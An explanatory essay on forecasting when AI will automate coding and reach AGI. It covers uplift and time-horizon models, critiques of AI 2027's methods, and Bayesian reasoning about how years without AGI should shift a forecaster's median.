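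A reader commenting on the August update questions whether any uplift figure can mark the milestone. Uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, and a team could be 20 times faster while still depending on its human members. Suppose AI does most of the coding instantly and the rest takes engineers 5% of the time the whole job used to take. The uplift is then 20x, but if the engineers' remaining work is indispensable, a company that dismissed them would produce nothing. The full model avoids this problem because it assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That seems reasonable in the long run, but it doesn't show that the last human task disappears at about 20x.

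### How well does anyone know the uplift?

Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between conflicting estimates. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's survey of its own staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research and development labour, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher.

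The doubling time depends even more on surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x in one survey and 4x about seven months later. The gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings of about two months each. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because the second figure was for Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because he defers to Greenblatt and Lifland, who both have the impression that uplift is growing more slowly.

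Staff at an AI company probably overestimate how much its product helps them. The group replies that this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration has been growing. That is correct if staff exaggerate the gain by the same factor each time, since the factor cancels. Other errors don't cancel, because the first gain was so close to zero. If the true uplift at the time of the first survey was 1.5x, there were only 2.6 doublings. The two surveys also used different samples and averages. The first figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. Starting with heavy users would, if anything, make the rise look smaller than it was.

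In July, METR (2026) estimated uplift from output instead of opinions. Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code on average, but this doesn't make them eight times as productive, since people write more code when it takes less effort. METR relates the quantities by M = g^σ / U^(σ−1), where M is the increase in code output, g is the coding uplift, U is the uplift for research as a whole, and σ measures how easily code can substitute for other research work. The estimate of U hardly depends on σ, but the estimate of g depends on it heavily and equals 8x at σ = 1.

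In Kokotajlo's calculation, an uplift of 8x today would leave 1.4 doublings, or seven months. An uplift of 1.04x, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, would leave 8.9 doublings, or 44 months. The true uplift is probably well inside that range, because the eightfold rise includes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and METR's study left out many of the people whom AI helps most.

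### Why the late tail is longer

If a forecaster's uncertainty about a growth rate is equal in both directions, the date could be late by more than it could be early. A doubling time of 5 months is a rate of 2.4 doublings a year, at which the 4.25 doublings take 21 months. If the true rate could be 1.6 higher or lower, they could take as little as 13 months or as long as 64, which is 8 months sooner or 43 months later. This happens because the waiting time is the number of doublings divided by the rate, so it grows without limit as the rate approaches zero but can't fall below zero however fast the growth.

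A small simulation can be done by hand. Let today's uplift be 1.5x, 2x or 3x, the doubling time 3.5, 5 or 8 months, and the uplift at Automated Coder 10x, 20x or 40x. If the three values of each input are equally likely and the inputs are independent, the 27 combinations are equally likely.

| Automated Coder arrives in | Combinations | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9 | 33% |
| 2028 | 11 | 41% |
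| 2029 | 4 | 15% |
| 2030 | 3 | 11% |

The median is still May 2028, with the earliest date 14 months before it and the latest 29 months after. A real simulation uses continuous distributions, so its tails extend further. The inputs also may not be independent. For example, someone who distrusts the staff surveys should lower both today's uplift and its growth rate, which would make the late tail longer than it is in the table.

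The full model lengthens the tail in another way. It measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explains that investment, chip production and research staff can't keep growing at their present rates into the 2030s. If Automated Coder hasn't arrived by then, and AI hasn't taken over much of the research, each further doubling of effective compute will take longer. As the AI Futures Project told a reader, a year of disappointing progress could therefore leave the forecasters less certain, because it would spread the probability over more of the distant years.

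Lifland's forecast for Automated Coder in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had a median of mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. The 10% date is 5 years before the median, and the 90% date is more than 50 years after it. For his colleague Brendan Halstead, the August 2026 model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. This implies that in each year between those dates, the chance of arrival averages about 20% if it hasn't happened yet.

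None of the 27 combinations gives "never", because the calculation assumes that the trend continues until it reaches the milestone. Its output applies only within a scenario such as "current methods suffice", and the forecaster still has to estimate the probability of that scenario.

### The time horizon and its missing finishing line

Until August 2026 the group relied instead on METR's time horizon, which is how long a task can take skilled people and still be completed by an AI system at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR derives it from tests on software tasks, so it is easier to measure than uplift. To use it, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's engineers.

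Forecasters disagree widely about the required horizon. For the model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, Lifland put the required 80% horizon at ten years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. The milestone was then a superhuman coder, which is somewhat harder to reach than Automated Coder. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement for Automated Coder from three years to one because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at his doubling time of four months. The AI Futures Project now doubts whether any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone.

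The measurements are also nearing their upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even Kokotajlo's reduced requirement of a year of work, about 2,000 hours, is seven doublings beyond that limit.

The shape of the curve is a bigger problem than either of these. Part of the *AI 2027* model assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction α, then n doublings take T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α. This total never exceeds T₀/α, however large n becomes. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, which gives the following waiting times before allowing for AI speeding up research.

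| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | – | Never | 45 months |

The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic changes the date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only 8 months if doubling times shrink, because the curve is nearly vertical by then. In the second case, the date depends mostly on α. Halving α to 5% would move the point at which the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 90.

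### titotal's critique and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, is the best-known criticism of this curve. The curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most probable date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The simulation also set α to 10% in every run, without allowing for uncertainty. Lifland later told AXRP that the value had just seemed roughly reasonable.

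titotal then fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He went on to draw six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, whose dates for a superhuman coder ran from mid-2026 to never. METR's plain exponential trend gave 2031 with Jurkovic's threshold and 2035 with Lifland's. So few data points can't settle which curve is right, and more parameters only make it easier to fit whichever story the forecaster prefers.

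The forecasters preferred a second method, which started from the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores. titotal found that the code never used the curve, because each forecaster had entered a date based on their own judgement. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those judgements.

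AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points, including the six curves. The group had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections and improvements moved the median of the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A bug in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI research accounted for nine months of the shift. The total shift of 27 months is longer than the wait in Kokotajlo's uplift calculation, and no distribution over the inputs had allowed for it.

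The group nevertheless defends growth that is faster than exponential. Its main argument runs as follows:

1. A task's length is the time it takes people to do it.
2. AI will one day be better than people at tasks of every length.
3. Such an AI would succeed however long the task was, so its horizon would be infinite.
4. An exponential curve never reaches infinity with a finite amount of effective compute.
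5. At some point, therefore, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially.

The third step is doubtful because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats people. An AI could be better than everyone at century-long tasks and still fail at most of them. Lifland would avoid this problem by assuming that a person doing the task always finishes eventually and using their time as the standard. He also argues that someone who can manage a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many.

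Even if both arguments succeed, they don't establish when growth speeds up or by how much. Lifland now assigns 90% probability to faster-than-exponential growth and bases its strength mainly on his intuitions about how much harder longer tasks are. He says he recorded those intuitions without looking at what they implied for α. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately choose a curve that reaches infinity in 2045. Lifland replied that forecasts will depend on people's intuitions until they agree on a trend to extrapolate.

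METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one parameter in the AI Futures model can move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It suggests that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range considerably. The calculations above support this, since values for today's uplift from 1.04x to 8x give dates only about three years apart. The dates are this close partly because the calculations assume a steady doubling time. That assumption matters less for uplift, which needs about four more doublings, than for a time horizon that needs seven or more beyond the measurable range.

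### Revenue as a third anchor

The group's August model can also use revenue to estimate how much effective compute Automated Coder requires. An earlier version of the idea, from December 2025, started with a frontier AI company's revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing by a factor of 4.1 annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

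In the new version, the forecasters use the leading AI developer's revenue and guess how high it will be when Automated Coder arrives. They tie revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks, so that slower growth in computing power also slows revenue growth. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year's progress. The forecasters expect growth to slow and use a median of fivefold to sevenfold a year, or a doubling every four to five months.

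Companies publish revenue figures or leak them to the press, so revenue is relatively easy to follow. But it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers, and nobody knows what revenue to expect at Automated Coder. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in that guess moves the predicted date by 15 months.

### How much is the agreement worth?

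Each forecaster weights the three methods and combines them in a mixture. Uplift gets the most weight because its value at Automated Coder is clearer than those of the other two measures, and its trend is closer to exponential. The three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so he was struck by the independent agreement and became slightly more confident.

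Averaging three similar distributions gives one about as wide as each of them, so the mixture itself doesn't justify more confidence. Confidence should rise only if the methods make separate errors. If three estimates are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the error of their average is typically 58% as large as that of a single estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figure is √((1 + 2 × 0.8)/3), or 93%, so the second and third methods add very little.

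The correlation between the three methods is probably high. The same people chose the inputs for all three after years of publishing forecasts for similar milestones. The methods also share one model of how fast effective compute grows, and Anthropic contributes to all three trends through its models, its staff surveys and its sales. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. They tried to choose their inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his uplift inputs.

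The three methods could easily have given dates ten years apart, so their agreement is still some evidence that the early dates don't come only from the odd definition of the time horizon. METR's simpler model is better evidence, because a different organisation built it. Its date of about 2032 is for the automation of 99% of AI research and development, which is a more demanding milestone than Automated Coder.

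### From coding to AGI

To forecast AGI, the AI Futures Project simulates progress from Automated Coder to the point where AI matches the best human experts in nearly all cognitive work. The most important quantity is research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Suppose that each tenfold improvement in software efficiency improves taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^M, and that the next tenfold improvement requires 10^β times as much accumulated effort. If M is greater than β, progress accelerates even without more chips. The estimate of M is based largely on surveys about how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, and on how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields. The group describes its step from research ability to general ability as very rough.

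In a simulation, a longer wait for Automated Coder should tend to come with a longer gap from there to AGI. Lifland argues that if Automated Coder arrives within a year, it must have needed relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress, so AGI probably needs little more. Linking the wait and the gap makes the distribution for AGI wider at both ends than drawing them independently would.

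Since August, the group has also made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who wants the probability that AGI will actually exist by a given year also has to allow for regulation and deliberate pauses, which would move some of the probability to later years.

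## What the absence of AGI so far should do to a forecast

When time passes without AGI, a forecaster should remove the probability assigned to the years that have passed and divide the rest by the survival probability. The three-scenario worked example gave a 24% probability of AGI by the end of 2030. If AGI has not arrived by then, 76% remains, so the 5.4% for 2031 becomes 5.4 / 76, or 7.1%, and the probability for every later year grows in the same proportion. After these four years without AGI, the median moves back about ten years, from the start of 2038 to about the end of 2047.

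The forecast moves so far because more than half of the "current methods" scenario's probability fell in the deleted years. Each scenario's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the chance of no AGI by the end of 2030 if that scenario is true, divided by the sum of these products across all scenarios.

| Scenario | Weight at the end of 2026 | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2030 | Product | New weight |
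|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 40% | 45% | 18% | 24% |
| AGI needs new ideas | 50% | 96% | 48% | 63% |
| Never | 10% | 100% | 10% | 13% |
| Total | 100% | – | 76% | 100% |

Deleting the years that have passed without AGI from the mixture automatically reweights the scenarios, so a forecaster who also lowers the weight of "current methods" by hand counts the same evidence twice. It is just as easy to double-count when updating someone else's forecast. A distribution drawn up at the end of 2026 already accounts for seventy years without AGI, so only the years since then need deleting.

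One more year without AGI seldom changes a forecast much. If 2027 passes without AGI, the weight of "current methods" falls from 40% to 37.5%. The absence of AGI is strong evidence only against scenarios in which it would very probably have arrived by now. Davidson applies the same reasoning to rival forecasting rules. Suppose one rule assigned a 50% probability to AGI not being built by the end of 2020, and another assigned 25%. If the two rules started with equal weights, the first now has two-thirds of the total weight and the second has one-third.

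Another good test of a distribution is to delete years that haven't happened yet and look at what remains. In the 2020 LessWrong thread, someone asked Kokotajlo what he would believe if 2040 came without AGI. His median was late 2034, and his curve implied only about a 30% chance that AGI would arrive after 2040. He thought this was about right, because by then science might have stagnated or been derailed by a war or some other disaster.

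### A known hazard rate

People sometimes expect the probability of AGI to "decay exponentially" over time. They may mean that later years get less probability because AGI could already have arrived, that each failure to reach AGI should lower the estimated hazard rate, or that the discoveries are getting harder. These claims affect the forecast date differently.

Suppose that the hazard rate is constant at λ a year and that the forecaster knows it. The survival probability then shrinks at the rate λS, which gives

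S(t) = e^(−λt) and p(t) = λe^(−λt).

This is the exponential distribution. Setting S(t) to one half gives a median wait of ln 2 / λ. At 5% a year, that is 0.693 / 0.05, or 13.9 years.

If ten years pass without AGI, the forecaster removes the probability assigned to those years and divides what remains by the survival probability. This gives S(10 + t) / S(10) = e^(−λt), the same curve they started with, so the median is still 13.9 years away. They have learned nothing from the wait because they already knew the hazard rate. Someone who has said "about fourteen years off" every year since 2000 may therefore be consistent.

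But their probability of AGI by a fixed date has to fall each year that AGI doesn't arrive. At the start of 2027, a hazard rate of 5% a year gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2040. If AGI still hasn't arrived at the start of 2034, that chance is 30%. A forecaster who moves their median later each year but still gives a 50% chance by the end of 2040 is contradicting themselves.

### An unknown hazard rate

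The absence of AGI so far is informative because nobody knows the hazard rate. If the rate had been 5% a year since 1956, the chance of reaching 2026 without AGI would have been e^(−3.5), or 3%. That should make a forecaster suspect a lower rate.

In the simplest case, the true rate is constant, and the forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be 20% or 2% a year. Their estimate for the first year is the average, 11%. After five years without AGI, the weight on the higher rate has dropped from 50% to 27%, and the estimate has dropped to 6.8%. After ten years, the weight is 12% and the estimate is 4.1%.

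For a full range of rates, a convenient prior over λ is itself exponential, with density βe^(−βλ). Its average is 1/β, so β = 20 years means that the forecaster starts with an average estimate of 5% a year. The forecast follows in four steps:

1. If the rate is λ, the chance of no AGI for t years is e^(−λt).
2. Averaging this over the prior gives the survival probability, S(t) = ∫₀^∞ βe^(−βλ) e^(−λt) dλ = β / (β + t).
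3. The rate at which S falls gives the probability density, p(t) = β / (β + t)².
4. Dividing p(t) by S(t) gives the hazard rate, h(t) = 1 / (β + t).

Bayes' rule gives the same result. After t years without AGI, the posterior density for λ is proportional to e^(−βλ) × e^(−λt), which has the same exponential form as the prior, with β + t in place of β.

After t years without AGI, the median remaining wait m solves (β + t) / (β + t + m) = ½, so m = β + t. Each further year without AGI lengthens the median wait by a year, so the median arrival date moves two years later.

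| Years without AGI | Hazard rate, known | Median wait | Hazard rate, unknown (β = 20) | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14 years | 5% | 20 years |
| 10 | 5% | 14 years | 3.3% | 30 years |
| 20 | 5% | 14 years | 2.5% | 40 years |
| 70 | 5% | 14 years | 1.1% | 90 years |

The two forecasters start with the same hazard rate, but the one who is unsure of it has a longer median wait from the beginning, because the low rates they consider possible make very long waits more likely. The probability of a century without AGI is 0.7% if the rate is known to be 5%, and 17% if it is unknown.

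Each additional year without AGI also lowers the estimate by less. The estimate in the table falls by a third in the first ten years, but after seventy years, one more year without AGI only lowers it from 1/90 to 1/91. Someone who finds the lack of AGI in 2026 very discouraging must therefore have had specific reasons to expect it that year.

### A hazard rate that really falls

The hazard rate could also decline, for instance because researchers find the easy ideas first. If it starts at λ₀ and falls by a fraction k a year, then λ(t) = λ₀e^(−kt). The hazard over the whole future adds up to λ₀/k, and the probability that AGI never arrives is e^(−λ₀/k). A rate that starts at 5% and falls by 3% a year gives a 19% chance that AGI never arrives. Under the exponential prior, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, although it may take thousands of years.

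If the forecaster knows λ₀ and k, they again learn nothing from failure, since they expected the decline from the start. In practice they know neither, and they can't tell from the absence of AGI whether the rate has fallen or was always low. Evidence that each advance takes more and more researchers would favour a falling rate. AI has recently been improving faster, but far more people and computing power are going into it, so discoveries per researcher may still be falling.

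### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The share of past trials that succeeded is too confident an estimate, because it would put the probability of AGI at zero after a single year without AGI.

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown probability of success, p, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first. After n failures, the density for p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The next trial therefore succeeds with probability

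∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = [1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1 / (n + 1)] = 1 / (n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

This is the unknown hazard rate model again, with time counted in whole years. With β = 1, the survival probability after n years is 1 / (n + 1), and the chance of arrival in the following year is 1 − S(n + 1) / S(n) = 1 / (n + 2). The results are identical because the two priors are equivalent. An exponential prior on λ with β = 1 makes e^(−λ), the chance of getting through a year without success, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

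If each year since 1956 counts as a trial, there were 70 failures by the end of 2026. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 1/72, or 1.4%, chance of arriving in 2027, and a 1 − 71/81, or 12%, chance of arriving by the end of 2036. Davidson, who counted failures up to 2020, got 20% for the same date. Nearly all of the difference comes from the shorter forecast window, which is ten years instead of his sixteen. Applying the rule to those ten years without counting the six failures since 2020 would give 13%.

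Davidson himself doesn't accept the 20%, because the rule starts from an implausibly high 50% chance of success in the first year of research.

### As long again

A heuristic that gives almost the same numbers is that something has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott based it on the Copernican idea that an observer has no special position. If the present is a random point in something's lifetime, the elapsed fraction f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The remaining lifetime is more than r times the elapsed time when f is below 1 / (1 + r), which has a probability of 1 / (1 + r). The chance that the remaining lifetime is longer than a third of the elapsed time is therefore 75%, the chance that it is longer than the elapsed time is 50%, and the chance that it is longer than three times the elapsed time is 25%.

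Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The heuristic gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell after 20.

One participant in the 2020 thread applied the heuristic to the years without AGI since the Dartmouth workshop and got quartiles of 21, 64 and 192 more years. The table repeats the calculation for 2026 and adds a later starting point, around the start of the current machine learning boom.

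| Start of the count | Year of the forecast | Years elapsed | Quartiles, in further years | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 2020 | 64 | 21, 64, 192 | 2041, 2084, 2212 |
| 1956 | 2026 | 70 | 23, 70, 210 | 2049, 2096, 2236 |
| 2012 | 2026 | 14 | 5, 14, 42 | 2031, 2040, 2068 |

Over six years, the median moved twelve years later, as it should when the hazard rate is unknown. The earlier formula gives Gott's formula when β = 0 and Laplace's rule when β = 1. After seventy years without AGI, their median waits differ by only one year.

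Under the Lindy effect, the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. This can happen because survivors become more robust, which lowers their hazard rate. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that it can also happen when the rate is constant or even rising, as long as the observer doesn't know how high it is, because age is then evidence that the rate was low all along. So a forecaster can apply the Lindy effect to the absence of AGI without believing that research is becoming less productive.

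There are better reasons to distrust the heuristic. People ask when AGI will arrive mostly when AI has just become impressive, so the moment of asking isn't random. The heuristic also ignores difficulty. Another participant in the thread objected that it puts researchers halfway to a rat's brain, a copy of a human brain and vast superintelligence, all at the same time. If people set all three goals in 1956, each gets a median of 2096. Choosing 2012 instead of 1956 as the starting year moves the median by 56 years, and the heuristic gives no basis for the choice.

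### The next year and growing effort

All of these priors make the next year more probable than any later one. A participant in the 2020 thread thought this gave too much probability to the coming months and years, since people could see that existing systems were not about to become AGI. He suggested a distribution that has a bump some years ahead and then a Laplace-like decline.

This early peak is sharper if the search has been shorter. With 70 failures, Laplace's rule gives 1.4% to 2027 and 1.1% to 2037, so the peak is slight. With 14 failures, counting from 2012, it gives 6.3% and 2.3%. A forecaster who is sure that AGI won't arrive in the next few years can delete the probability on those years too, and divide the rest by the total that remains. Davidson notes that his analysis extends easily to someone who can rule out the next six years but has no idea after that.

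A rising hazard rate would also change the most probable year. Since p(t) = h(t)S(t), the yearly probability rises as long as the hazard rate grows by more than its own square each year. For a hazard rate of 1.4%, the square is only 0.02 percentage points, so even a slight upward trend puts the most probable year after 2027.

Growing research effort could produce that trend. Suppose that every unit of effort has the same known chance of producing AGI and that cumulative effort doubles every year. The cumulative probability would climb from 10% to 90% in about four and a half years. But nobody knows the chance per unit of effort or how fast effort will keep growing, and averaging over the possibilities gives a much flatter curve. A 10% chance of AGI by 2040 therefore doesn't make it nearly certain by the middle of that decade, although some people have concluded that it does.

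The uncertainty can even cancel the effect of growing effort completely. If we apply Gott's heuristic to effort instead of years, there is a 50% probability that AGI will need at least as much effort again as people have already spent. The probability that AGI has not arrived by a later date is then E₀/E, where E₀ is the total effort so far and E is the total by that date. If total effort grows exponentially at a rate g, this probability is e^(−gt) after time t, which means the hazard rate is constant at g. It stays constant because continued failure lowers the estimated chance of success per unit of effort exactly as fast as effort grows.

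Davidson assumed in his projections that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036. If total researcher-years grow at the same rate, they double in 6.6 years. The quartiles for AGI, counted from the end of 2026, then fall in 2029, 2033 and 2040, instead of 2049, 2096 and 2236. The commenter who in 2020 suggested counting researcher-years expected this kind of result, because most of the field's work was recent.

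Effort is a better measure than time, since AGI depends on the work done and not on the passing of years. The heuristic is still very generous, because it allows a real chance that the remaining work is small compared with the work already done. Davidson starts from more cautious priors and finds that counting researchers or computing power instead of years raises the probability of AGI by 2036 by a factor of two to four.

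These priors give medians ranging from 2033 to 2096, so the absence of AGI so far isn't enough to determine a date. They are most useful within a scenario such as "AGI needs new ideas", where the forecaster has little other evidence.

### When should a median slip?

Even without any news, a median moves later as time passes. The median date M is where the survival probability is half its present value, S(M) = ½S(t). Differentiating both sides gives

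dM/dt = h(t) / h(M).

Each year that passes without AGI moves the median later by a number of years equal to the present hazard rate divided by the hazard rate expected at the median. If the rate is constant, the median moves one year later. If the rate is unknown and has an exponential prior, the median moves two years later. If the forecaster expects the rate to be much higher later on, the median moves only a few months. Any other change in the median, including any move to an earlier date, must come from other news, from rethinking the forecast or from a change in the question.

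The median forecast on Metaculus's easier question, about "weakly general" AI, has moved later over time. It was October 2026 when the question had 1,581 forecasters. It had moved to April 2027 by August 2025 and to August 2028 by July 2026.

The last of these moves could have happened without forecasters becoming more doubtful about AI, simply because time passed without AGI. In August 2025 they had put a quarter of the probability before 9 January 2026, according to Metaculus. If the probability between that date and the median was evenly spread, about 36% lay before late July 2026. Deleting that 36% moves the median to around the middle of 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier, so the news of that year may well have led forecasters to expect AGI sooner. Another possible reason is that some users never came back to delete the months that had passed.

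The median for the easier question has since moved earlier. In a copy of Metaculus's question list stored on 26 October 2026, it is 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The median for the harder question is November 2030, two years earlier than in July. Unless the stored figures were already some weeks old, a quarter of the probability for the easier question lay in the past. That would be a mistake if everyone agreed that no system had yet passed, but it could be reasonable if an untested system already meets the criteria.

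### The AI Futures medians

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists two forecasters' median dates for AGI, going back to forecasts from 2018. The early medians are rough, and some were reconstructed from probabilities for other dates.

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
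| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median came forward by 29 years. He attributes this partly to AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, which he had badly underestimated, and to higher scores than he expected on research engineering tasks. He thinks spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines also contributed in 2024. That may have taught him good arguments, but it isn't evidence about AI the way a test score is.

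Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians both moved later during 2025, by more than the passing of time would explain. Suppose Kokotajlo had put 10% on AGI arriving in 2025 and about 15% on each year around his median. Ruling out 2025 would have moved his median by four months, but it actually moved by well over two years. He said in November that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland's median moved later by two years in July, mainly because the group had corrected its model, and by another two in November because of interim results from the next model. Forecasters who correct an error learn something new about their own reasoning, even if nothing has changed in AI.

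In April 2026, AI Futures Project reversed direction and moved its medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizon, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The group also noted the commercial success of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

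The medians in the August update were slightly earlier again, but the forecasters were answering a different question, since they now all assumed the fastest feasible development. Some forecasters at the AI Futures Project had already been assuming this. For the others, leaving out possible government intervention would make their medians earlier even without any news about AI.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. According to the blogger thezvi in *Quickly, There's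 No Time*, Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group now also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was a METR investigation inside Anthropic, which estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this. As thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help to show how long the acceleration can last. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

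Other news from the same month pointed the other way. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because it hasn't published figures in the same detail, so his account and the METR report may both be right about the companies they cover. A forecaster who responds only to the METR report leaves out Naam's evidence.

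### Movements a forecaster can predict

At the end of 2026, the forecaster in the worked example gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 24%. They can already calculate how that figure could change over the next year. If AGI arrives in 2027, which has a 4% chance, the figure will rise to 100%. Otherwise, it will fall to 20 / 96, or 20.8%. The average of these two figures, weighted by their likelihood, is 0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 20.8% = 24%.

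So the forecaster can be fairly sure of a small fall, but an unlikely large rise balances it exactly. The same holds for any evidence E that might turn up about an event A, because the rules of probability require that

P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E).

The right-hand side is the average posterior, so it must equal the prior. A forecaster who expects, on average, to hold a higher probability next year has a reason to raise their probability today.

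A forecaster's median can be expected to move in one direction even when their probabilities are coherent. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to AGI in 2030 and a 40% chance to AGI in 2060, and will soon learn which is right. Their median is 2030, and it will either stay there or move to 2060, so on average it will move twelve years later. If the percentages were reversed, the median would be 2060 and could only move earlier. The mean date, 2042 in the first case, has no expected movement, but for AGI the mean is usually infinite because forecasts give some probability to AGI never arriving.

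A median that keeps moving later is therefore poor evidence of bias. A better check is whether the probabilities a forecaster gave for fixed dates, on many separate questions, tend to move in one direction. Kokotajlo and Lifland each give a series for only one event, and they responded to much of the same news, so we can't tell from their records whether either updates too slowly.

thezvi makes that accusation about the forecasters who changed their minds in November. He thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been open enough about their pace of development, and that many people were "fixing their failure to update previously". On the other hand, he also reports that Kokotajlo had given only about 4% to an acceleration like the one METR found, and a coherent forecaster should move a long way after such a surprise. They should also move slightly in the opposite direction whenever the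 surprise fails to happen. If it would raise a probability from 25% to 60%, then its absence should lower the probability to (0.25 − 0.04 × 0.60) / 0.96, or 23.5%. Forecasters who make the large jumps but skip these small reductions will end up with dates that are too early.

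## Davidson's prior for AGI based on earlier research efforts

The priors of Laplace and Gott use only the time that has passed without AGI. In his 2021 report, Davidson also tries to account for how hard AGI looked before anyone attempted to build it and how long other ambitious research has taken. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, giving the number of AI researchers, the computing power they use and the news that they haven't built AGI. He asks what probability this person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

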